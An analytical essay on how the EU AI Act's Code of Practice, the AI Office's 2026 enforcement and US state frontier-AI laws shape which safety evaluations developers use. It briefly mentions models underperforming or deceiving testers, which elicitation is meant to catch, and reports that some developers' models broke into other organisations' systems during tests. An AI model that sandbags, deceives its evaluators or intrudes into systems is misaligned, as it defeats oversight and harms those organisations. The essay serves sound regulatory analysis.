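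| Quality floor | Validity, reproducibility and elicitation (Appendix 3) | How to show that the evaluation is good enough |
| Suggested default | 20 business days for an evaluation (Appendix 3.4) | A different period |
| Named control with an equivalence clause | Security controls (Measure 6.2, Appendix 4) | Another control that achieves the same objective |
| Condition of an exemption | Light-weight benchmarks (Appendix 2.2) | Whether to seek the exemption, and which relevant benchmarks to run |
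| Requirement | Open-ended testing, outside evaluators, five random samples | Very little |

The examples in Measure 3.2 are question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing), human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations and proxy evaluations for classified materials. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it. Proxy evaluations for classified materials replace secret knowledge with something similar that testers are allowed to see.

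No item on the list is compulsory. Measure 3.2 introduces the list with "examples" rather than "including", which the chapter's glossary defines as introducing the minimum that a term requires. The measure on monitoring a model after release is stricter, because signatories have to "take into account" its example methods, such as user feedback and rewards for people who report faults.

Developers can choose their evaluation methods, but they must ensure that the evaluations are "at least state-of-the-art", internally valid (the result is accurate in the test setting), externally valid (the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducible. The glossary offers ways to show each of these qualities, such as large samples, repeated runs and independent replication, and allows others.

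The strictest part concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model underperforms or deceives them. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and give the model the tools it is likely to have when people use it. Running a benchmark once with a plain prompt would probably not meet these requirements.

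The floor depends partly on what other companies do. "Best practice" means what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk, and the state of the art is the forefront that goes beyond it. If the leading developers all ran uplift studies for biological risk, a developer that did not would have trouble arguing that its evaluations met the floor, even though the list in Measure 3.2 had not changed. The February version of SB 1047 had a similar effect because it made rivals' testing procedures part of the guidance. Recital (a) allows a developer to use a less advanced method if that method can "conclusively" rule out the risk, but very few methods can do so for catastrophes.

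Evaluation teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. The example sets neither a minimum nor a maximum, but a developer in a hurry to release a model can treat it as the default. A team can run benchmarks and red-teaming in 20 days, but it could not repeat the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, which took twice as long before anyone analysed the results.

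The chapter goes further on company governance. Signatories must allocate responsibility for systemic risk, and they are presumed to have done so if they have a board-level committee, an executive responsible for the risk, another who monitors it without also running the business that creates it, and an internal audit function. A company may organise itself differently, but only this structure brings the presumption. It works as a small safe harbour, and companies are likely to copy it for the same reason they would copy a larger one.

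Appendix 4 pairs each security objective with a control. To prevent unauthorised copying of a model's parameters, for instance, the developer restricts access to every device that stores them and sets up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. Measure 6.2 contains the chapter's clearest equivalence clause, which lets a developer deviate from a listed control if its alternative achieves the same objective. The developer must justify the alternative in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office when it releases a model.

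This clause has a fair chance of working, because security engineers can often test whether a different control stops the copying. But the developer's report must also describe how far its measures align with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND, as an example. A private research report thus becomes a natural reference point for regulators. No comparable clause covers evaluations, so there the developer has to rely on the examples being open-ended and on broader wording elsewhere.

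Benchmarks are optional under Measure 3.2, but Appendix 2.2 requires them of a developer that wants lighter duties. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have either been on the market before the chapter appeared or gone through the full risk assessment.

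If a model meets the conditions for a risk, the developer can skip outside evaluation of that risk before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for it afterwards. If the model meets the conditions for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly report updates. The first version of SB 1047 had a similar shortcut.

The exemption is sensible, since a full assessment of every minor model would waste effort. But it gives a proxy that is easy to run more influence than those that take more work. A new model could lose the exemption because of a score that made little difference to what a beginner could do. The drafters partly foresaw this and allow developers to disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A model with a flat score could also keep the exemption despite a change that the benchmark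 doesn't measure, because the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about.

Signatories must run open-ended tests, which look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed script. Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is similarly safe or the signatory searched early for evaluators and found none, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

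Measure 7.3 requires "at least five, random samples" of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report, and the AI Office can request more. Its examples of what to send are completions, generations and trajectories (records of the steps a model took during a task). An official can read five of these and form some idea of whether the score is fair. The requirement rests on the assumption that evaluations produce readable behaviour, so it is awkward to apply to those that don't.

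### Replacing an uplift study with evidence from inside the model

Suppose a developer has filtered dangerous virology out of its training data and wants to show that its new model gives a beginner no real help in making a pathogen. It could run an uplift study, but that is expensive and, as Hong and colleagues found, can still leave a wide range of possible effects. So the developer prefers to examine the model's internals instead.

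As a neural network processes a prompt, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect in the activations whether the model is representing a particular piece of knowledge. In this example, the probes find the relevant knowledge in an older, unfiltered model but not in the new one. The developer argues that a model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't contain.

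Under Measure 3.2, the developer may leave out the uplift study because such studies are only an example. The probes can also count as a model evaluation, which the glossary defines broadly as a technique for assessing systemic risk. The glossary's definition of an "appropriate" method includes innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Appendix 3.4 gives evaluation teams access to a model's activations where appropriate, so the drafters evidently expected some evaluators to examine a model's internals.

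#### Where the developer has to justify the probes

The developer first has to connect the probes to its own definition of acceptable risk. For biological weapons, Measure 4.1 requires the developer to write measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. If a tier is "gives a beginner substantial help with laboratory work", the probe result is only indirect evidence, while an uplift study would measure that help directly. A tier that refers to specific knowledge would suit the probes better, but the developer would then have to justify why that tier keeps the risk acceptable.

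Appendix 3.1 is harder to satisfy because the developer must show external validity, meaning that the probes are a good guide to what happens when a real person uses the model. A probe can miss knowledge that the model stores in a form the researchers didn't anticipate. The most convincing check would be to run both probes and uplift studies on several models and see whether low probe readings go with low uplift. But that requires the expensive uplift studies the developer wanted to avoid. A developer could pay for the comparison once and reuse the result, at least until a new kind of model made it doubtful, but would save nothing on the first model.

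Under Measure 7.3 the developer has to describe how it ran and scored the evaluation and, where a comparison applies, how the scores compare with human baselines. For the five samples it could send prompts with the matching probe readings, since the measure's list of outputs is open-ended. Those readings are harder for an official to judge by eye than a conversation, so the developer would have to add an explanation or offer its code and data. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of their reasons for choosing a method, whether conventional or innovative. A developer can justify a familiar benchmark in a paragraph, but justifying the probes would take something closer to a research paper.

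The glossary's definition of "appropriate" gives the developer a stronger argument than recital (f), because it expressly covers risk assessment. The recital favours more efficient alternatives that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes". That wording fits methods of controlling risk, such as a more efficient filter that blocks as much. An uplift study provides evidence about risk, so there is no safety outcome for the probes to equal. The AI Office could still read the recital generously, as covering an equally reliable estimate of the risk, and the chapter's instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose supports that reading.

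#### Where the probes can only be an addition

The probes cannot replace open-ended testing, which Measure 3.2 requires in every case, or the work of eliciting the model's full abilities, since the developer has to match what a capable misuser could get out of the model. Someone who obtained the parameters might train the missing knowledge back in, and probing the released version wouldn't show how easily. The developer would have to attempt that retraining and observe what the retrained model does, even if it also applied the probes again.

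Outside evaluators must also test the model for this risk. They could use probes if they had the skill and access, but deeper access raises the danger of theft and requires extra security. Since they are independent, they may also prefer red-teaming, and their reports go into the same file. The glossary mentions evidence about a model's "inner workings" as one way to support an evaluation's internal validity. An official would most easily accept probes in that role, as a check on a conventional test.

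The developer therefore avoids one uplift study but has to validate and explain a new method, while almost every other part of the process stays the same. Most developers would probably run a familiar evaluation and submit the probes as extra material, even though the Code permits the substitution.

Leaving the Code would not make it easier to use the probes. A non-signatory could offer them as alternative adequate means, but Article 55 would still require evaluation by "standardised protocols", and a new probing technique is not one. The Code is more open to innovation than the statute it explains. A signatory can also point to the Commission's finding that the Code is an adequate way to comply with the article, although the Code could not override the article if the Commission held that using the probes violated it.

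#### How the expected method could change

The chapter protects against lock-in better than a fixed list in a statute would. Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report when new work materially improves the state of the art in evaluation or undermines the external validity of the tests it ran, if this seriously weakens its case that the risk is acceptable. If somebody showed that probes predicted real misuse better than uplift studies, other developers would have to reconsider their evidence. A finding that probes missed dangerous knowledge would also count against a developer that relied on them.

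The drafters could also revise the Code, but signatories may have to agree. The third draft's preamble let signatories choose whether to sign any update, so a developer content with the old expectations could decline. It is quicker for a better method to replace the old one through the state-of-the-art clause, but the chapter does not appoint anyone to decide when that has happened, and someone must first pay to compare the methods.

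## The EU AI Office in 2026: information requests, checklists and scores for evaluators

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce Article 55. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Its officials must decide whether a developer's evaluations were "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", and the Code gives them few fixed criteria for doing so.

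The EU AI Office has held private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since August 2025, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office prefers to start with these dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. Developers that signed the Code also meet officials in a Signatory Taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, they discussed how information on models' real-world use could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

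Drift can happen in such meetings without leaving a public record. A developer that learns which evidence satisfied the officials will probably bring the same kind next time.

### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but the Commission's statements rule that out. In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. On the same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited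 a Commission spokesman as saying the requests had gone to more than 30 companies. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

The Commission has not named the recipients. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright and training-data rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests on safety and security, but didn't say how many. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on Article 55.

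Some developers received no request, which Virkkunen attributed to the Commission's very close dialogue with them in recent months. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that a spokesman also said the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It is unclear from these statements whether those two companies also got a formal letter, but a developer that cooperates informally seems to have some chance of avoiding one.

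Virkkunen described the safety questions in general terms. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. None of the questions she described names a particular evaluation.

The question about access nevertheless assumes that a developer uses external evaluators, an expectation that comes from the Code, not Article 55. A developer that received this question without having signed the Code would have to address that expectation, by describing its arrangements or explaining why it had none, even though the legal basis of the request was the Act.

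Mätzler reads the requests similarly. He says the Office now expects developers to have checked whether the rules apply to them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative, and to be either signatories of the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires less. A non-signatory has to show by adequate alternative means that it meets the Act's obligations, but it doesn't have to comply with the Code's chapters. Mätzler may have been writing loosely, and he is one lawyer interpreting one round of letters. But his clients are likely to act on advice like this, and if they do, the Code will shape the work of firms that declined to sign it.

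The threat of fines also encourages developers to use familiar evidence. Under Article 91, a request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mondaq's note advises developers to keep their risk assessments, incident records and cybersecurity documents ready for scrutiny, and suggests starting from companies' existing procedures for data protection inspections. A developer that relied on an unusual evaluation would have to explain it fully before the deadline or risk a fine for leaving something out.

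### Scores for external evaluators

The Code says that external evaluators must be qualified and independent. In June 2026 the AI Office began asking experts what that should mean in practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited organisations to a workshop on requirements for evaluators that developers hire under the Code. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them took part online on 15 July.

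The Office presented a system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the Office's report of 21 October, which groups the criteria into qualification and independence. An evaluator should have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess systemic risk, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

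The Commission says the proposal received positive feedback along with questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in the report. It calls the report its current view, which may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is an obvious source of disagreement. Developers normally pay the evaluators they hire, and only a few companies build models of this kind. An evaluator with four equally large clients, for example, would get a quarter of its income from each and could hardly afford to lose one. If the Office marked evaluators down heavily for this dependence, few specialists would score well, but if it didn't, a high score for independence would mean little.

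A score for evaluators would not prescribe an evaluation method, but it could still narrow the choice. The Office chose the workshop's participants partly by their record of high-quality evaluations, and its call mentioned red-teaming, uplift studies and "white-box" evaluations, in which the tester can examine the inside of the model. If the scoring system also rewards experience, organisations with established methods will do best. A new group with a better method would start with a low score, and a cautious developer would hire someone else. The participating organisations were also likely to be among those that developers hire, so they had a stake in the criteria they were discussing, though the Office would have had trouble finding knowledgeable people without one.

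A strict score could also reduce outside testing, because the Code excuses a signatory that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. If the Office raises its standard, developers could truthfully report more often that nobody met it.

Experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model on its behalf are covered by a binding regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, not by the scoring system. While the Commission was preparing rules of this kind, a network of evaluators peer-reviewed external evaluations to inform how such tests should be done, according to *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the final regulation as covering access to models, the selection of experts and the procedure for fines, and mentions no particular evaluation.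 So far, the Office has become more specific mainly in non-binding documents.

### Two checklists

One of those documents concerns company governance. Commitment 8 of the Code requires a developer to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. On 28 October the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these three measures and what developers should do first.

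The study begins with legal interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose of the provision, along with general principles of EU law. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for the measure on allocating responsibility.

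That measure covers four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. According to its abstract, the study gives this measure the most attention because it most needs clarification. "Healthy risk culture" is surely vaguer, but it is also much harder to turn into a checklist, whereas an official can confirm from an organisation chart that a company has filled four roles. The Code already presumes that companies with a certain structure have allocated responsibility properly, and a checklist gives companies another reason to adopt that structure.

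The study is best read as informed advice. Its catalogue entry lists the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, as the author. But the entry describes a report that answers a research question, and it doesn't present the conclusions as the Commission's official interpretation. A developer can ignore the study without breaking any rule. However, a compliance officer who finds a checklist under the department's name will probably use it, and an official who has to judge ten companies' arrangements might too.

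Private organisations also write checklists. METR, a research non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, published a fill-in safety framework for a hypothetical developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code, and the November 2025 version added California's SB 53. A key in the later version marks which passages come from the Code or the Act, which from SB 53, and which from neither.

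The unmarked passages include methods that the Code offers only as examples. Once a developer copies them into its own framework, they become commitments. The template also fills in details. In the November version, the developer promises light evaluations at several points during development, including each time the model's effective compute doubles (roughly, its training computation adjusted for more efficient methods). A placeholder follows for the developer's justification of the points chosen. The August version defines an example risk tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers and that developers should feel free to use others.

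In the November version of its template, METR states that it doesn't believe the text is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that it wouldn't recommend the template if regulation did not require such a document. Commitment 1 of the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so a developer that adopted the template unchanged would be filing a document that METR itself considers inadequate.

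It is unclear whether any developer has used METR's text. METR gave up its copyright, so companies can copy the text without credit, and the only trace might be similar wording in their published frameworks. The largest developers already had frameworks before the Code, so a small company facing the same duties for the first time would have more reason to start from METR's text, as small meat plants did with the food regulators' guides. So far, its influence on the AI Office is only a possibility, though officials would find it convenient if several developers used the same headings.

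### Who decides what is state of the art

METR can disclaim the phrase "state of the art", but an AI Office official who receives a developer's framework has to apply it. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what developers have to do.

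EU law limits how the Office can fill this gap by requiring its measures to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) work out what that means for evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Nine of the 22 co-authors worked at the AI Office, though all wrote in a personal capacity.

Proportionality has three parts. Let *v*(*e*) be how much an evaluation *e* reveals about a risk, and *b*(*e*) the burden it places on the developer.

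- An evaluation is suitable if *v*(*e*) reaches some minimum. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in a model's performance, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.
- It is necessary if no other evaluation reveals at least as much at a lower burden.
- It is balanced if its burden is not clearly out of proportion to what it reveals, given how risky the model looks and what the developer can afford.

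In principle, the necessity test works against lock-in. Suppose three evaluations have burdens of 1, 4 and 10 and reveal 3, 6 and 9 units of information. All three are necessary, because each reveals more than any less burdensome one. If someone then invents an evaluation with a burden of 3 that reveals 7 units, the evaluation with a burden of 4 fails the test, because the new one is less burdensome and reveals more, and the Office would have no lawful basis for continuing to require the old one.

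In practice, nobody can reduce the information an evaluation provides to one number. Mougan and colleagues stress that this information has several dimensions and that the measurements are uncertain. A new evaluation might be more realistic than the old one but less sensitive to small improvements, so neither is clearly better. The Office then has to make what Mougan and colleagues call a normative judgement. I expect it to choose the familiar evaluation in most of these cases, because officials already know how to read its results.

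The paper illustrates the method with three evaluations of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval takes few resources to run because it shows the model which pieces of code contain the planted flaws. Failure even with this help is reassuring, but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to need the most resources. Mougan and colleagues conclude that each can be necessary at some level of effectiveness. They suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there are signs of higher risk.

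They offer this only as a simplified example, and it has no legal force. But a developer now knows three evaluations that people at the AI Office have examined in detail and found useful, so running one of them is safer than designing a new one. The field is small, and one co-author, Vasilios Mavroudis, also helped to create HonestCyberEval.

### Would an official process slow the drift?

Eder and colleagues, mainly from universities and policy institutes, want a more open way to update the state of the art. In a joint memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank, they argue that developers' own practice can't settle what counts as the state of the art. The Code places it beyond the practice that developers accept, so they conclude that a wider group of experts must validate it. Under their proposal, anyone could advance the state of the art with claims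 that hold up under peer review, independent reproduction or structured consultation of experts.

The memo proposes three criteria for a measure. It must be available, meaning developers can feasibly adopt it, although a developer may keep sensitive details confidential. It must be proportionate, meaning no less burdensome option works as well, though uncertain or high risks justify a greater burden. It must also be verifiable, meaning people other than the developer can check the claims made for it.

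The process has three steps. First, somebody monitors where current measures fall short, for example because of a new risk. Then researchers, developers or civil society groups work on the gap and share their evidence with the AI Office. Finally, the Office assesses whether the new measure meets the criteria, with help from its Scientific Panel if needed, and announces the result. The Future Society's summary also recommends a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.

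The developer that wanted to replace an uplift study with probes of its model's internals today has to persuade the officials handling its file, and the next developer has to start again. Under the memo's process, it could submit its evidence once. Probes would probably meet the availability criterion. Proportionality would depend on whether low probe readings correspond to low uplift, and verifiability would require giving outside researchers access to the model's activations. If the Office accepted the evidence, every developer could use probes with much less risk. But the first developer would still bear most of the cost while its competitors benefited for free, so it might prefer to run the uplift study.

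A register would formalise the drift toward prescribed methods. Developers can now argue that no list exists and that their own method is as good as any other. Once the Office publishes a list, a method that isn't on it would look inferior, even if the Code allows it. The list would also affect developers that never signed the Code, because Article 55 itself refers to the state of the art.

But without a published list, officials would still form expectations about methods in compliance dialogues, and the Signatory Taskforce would still pass them to signatories, as The Future Society notes it already does. Outsiders can't easily challenge expectations they have never seen. A published list would at least let a researcher show that a listed method no longer works.

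Whether the process slowed lock-in would depend on how entries leave the register, but the memo's three steps mostly cover how they get in. If removing a measure took as much evidence as adding one, old evaluations would accumulate beside new ones, as happened with the diesel tests. An expiry date for every entry would help, because somebody would then have to defend an old evaluation to keep it. The process also needs people to run it. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Those experts have other work, and they also support enforcement under the Act.

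Another proposal lists no methods. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks the Code leaves too much to developers. Her example is OpenAI's tests of the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026. When the model refused a dangerous request, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. Martino Lena finds it defensible, but says that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

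She wants the Office to maintain a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, and to require them to explain each judgement without prescribing the answer. That would be less restrictive than a register of approved methods. She also expects it to show which positions developers share and which developers are consistent outliers. A developer that learned it was an outlier would have to either defend its choice to the Office or switch to the common one, and switching would usually be easier.

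## US state laws: company-written frameworks and the auditors who check them

California, New York and Illinois each have a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers in these states are thus bound mostly by text they wrote themselves, whereas in the EU, officials interpret a code drafted by outside experts. None of the three state laws prescribes a particular evaluation.

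California acted first, when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of the model's parameters. Before releasing a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

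No operative section of SB 53 imposes an outcome duty, such as a requirement to keep risk acceptably low. The legislature only declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, SB 53 is management-based regulation. A developer could comply by writing a weak plan and following it, as long as the plan covered the ten required topics and the developer didn't mislead anyone about the risk. If a developer breaks its own plan, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

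New York's RAISE Act started closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature first passed required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised this version for giving the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected in an accompanying memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

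Legislators responded to the objection that the outcome duty was vague by replacing the article with one modelled on California's, whose transparency requirements do not ban the release of dangerous models. They could have kept the duty and listed the tests that make a release reasonable. Complaints about vagueness can therefore lead lawmakers either to prescribe a method or to give up the outcome.

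Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald. The law copies California's ten topics and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. California's legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement in response to the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

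| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

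Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing the "same core regulatory template".

### How outside methods get into a company's own document

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" as the first of the ten topics. This is the only topic that refers a developer to other people's methods. The other two states have the same clause.

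On its face, the clause is weak. A developer has to describe how it approaches such standards, so it could presumably say that it had read one and rejected half of it as not useful. SB 1047 would have left developers roughly the same freedom by requiring them to "consider" guidance. New York's wording is stricter. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle a standard, so a general sentence is less likely to be enough.

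Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide METR published for laboratory staff, that the commitments in a California framework are legally binding. If a developer writes in its framework that it follows a certain NIST document, it turns voluntary advice into a promise that the state can enforce.

The same happens with European material. Most of the big developers have also signed the EU Code, and one framework is easier to maintain than two. The Code gives 20 business days for an evaluation only as an example, but Kodama and Chen, in their summary for laboratory staff, write "at least twenty business days of access recommended". If a developer committed to 20 days in its single framework, an evaluation that took 15 could break Californian law.

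Developers have a reason to promise less in their frameworks. A company can be fined for skipping a particular uplift study it committed to run before every release, but it is very hard to catch a company breaking a promise to run "appropriate evaluations." Binding frameworks may therefore slow the drift toward prescribed methods, at least on paper, because companies avoid naming specific tests. How long that lasts depends on who has to check the frameworks.

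### How alike the frameworks are

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and chose the nine elements it looked for, so it isn't a neutral observer.

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Mitigations when a model is deployed | 12 |
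| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's parameters | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Eliciting the model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

The companies agree most about organisation and controls and least about elicitation, which determines whether an evaluation result means much. They also cover similar dangers. Eleven of the twelve include biological or chemical weapons in some form, though only six include AI that speeds up AI research.

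The frameworks are even less alike in their definitions. Several of the biological thresholds that METR quotes depend on how much a model helps someone with limited training, but the companies measure that help differently. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but the quoted definition doesn't fix a baseline. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which blocked AI tools for its control group, would fit Google DeepMind's definition well but OpenAI's only loosely, because the internet changed between 2021 and 2025. Two companies could therefore run the same study on the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

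Companies also differ in how they express thresholds. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmark scores. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave "important flexibility" while the science is young.

A second comparison started from the regulator's text. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant quotes from at least five companies.

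This shows that the measures have precedent, but it is fairly weak evidence that companies follow the same practices. Five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, the five may differ from one measure to the next, and a passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it. Stelling and colleagues say that their mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance. They did want it to inform talks between regulators and developers, and it could have a practical effect there, because a drafter who can point to five companies already doing something has a good answer to the complaint that a measure is unworkable.

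### Practice first, then law

The dates suggest that the state laws adopted an existing shared practice. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. When METR published its first comparison that August, the policies it studied already had capability thresholds, security for model parameters and deployment mitigations in common. SB 53 appeared in January 2025. Its text includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks "as an industry best practice". New York's bill repeats the finding almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026).

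Governments were already involved before 2025. They hosted the Seoul summit, the EU had been negotiating the AI Act for years, and SB 1047 was introduced in the California legislature in February 2024. Some companies may have written a policy partly to show that they didn't need a law. The published documents don't show how much this motive mattered, and companies' own accounts would not help much.

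Legislators also adopted only some of what the company policies contained. Eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development, but none of the three state laws requires them. The laws instead require developers to describe how they review their mitigations when deciding whether to deploy, which is a weaker requirement. Companies also have more reason to soften a halting commitment than any other once breaking it carries a penalty.

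The laws add pressure on companies to keep their frameworks alike. In the same SB 53 finding, the legislature says that not all developers report consistently and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Before 2026, a company that departed from the common pattern had to explain itself only to its critics. Now a large company must cover the ten topics, publish a justification for each material change, and describe how it approaches what its competitors regard as best practice.

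One advantage of this arrangement over a written prescription is that a developer can adopt a better evaluation without waiting for a legislature or agency to act. The developer adds the evaluation to its framework and publishes the reason within 30 days.

### What an auditor needs

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

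The fines are small for companies of this size. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with revenue above $500 million, a first fine would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer would probably worry more about a published report listing its deviations.

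#### Criteria

An auditor compares what a company did with what it should have done. Financial auditors have two sets of standards, one for how companies prepare accounts and one for how auditors check them. The Illinois Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which corresponds to the standards for checking accounts. In place of standards for preparing accounts, an auditor has the Act's ten topics and what the developer wrote under them.

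The ten topics are easy to check, because a framework either covers cybersecurity or doesn't. How easily an auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework depends on how precisely the framework is written. If it promises a named benchmark before each release and a response above a stated score, the auditor can look up the score. If it promises appropriate evaluations, the auditor has to decide what was appropriate, and will naturally look at the EU Code, METR's comparison and other clients. Even xAI's policy, one of the most quantitative, outlines thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", so an auditor couldn't treat all of them as promises.

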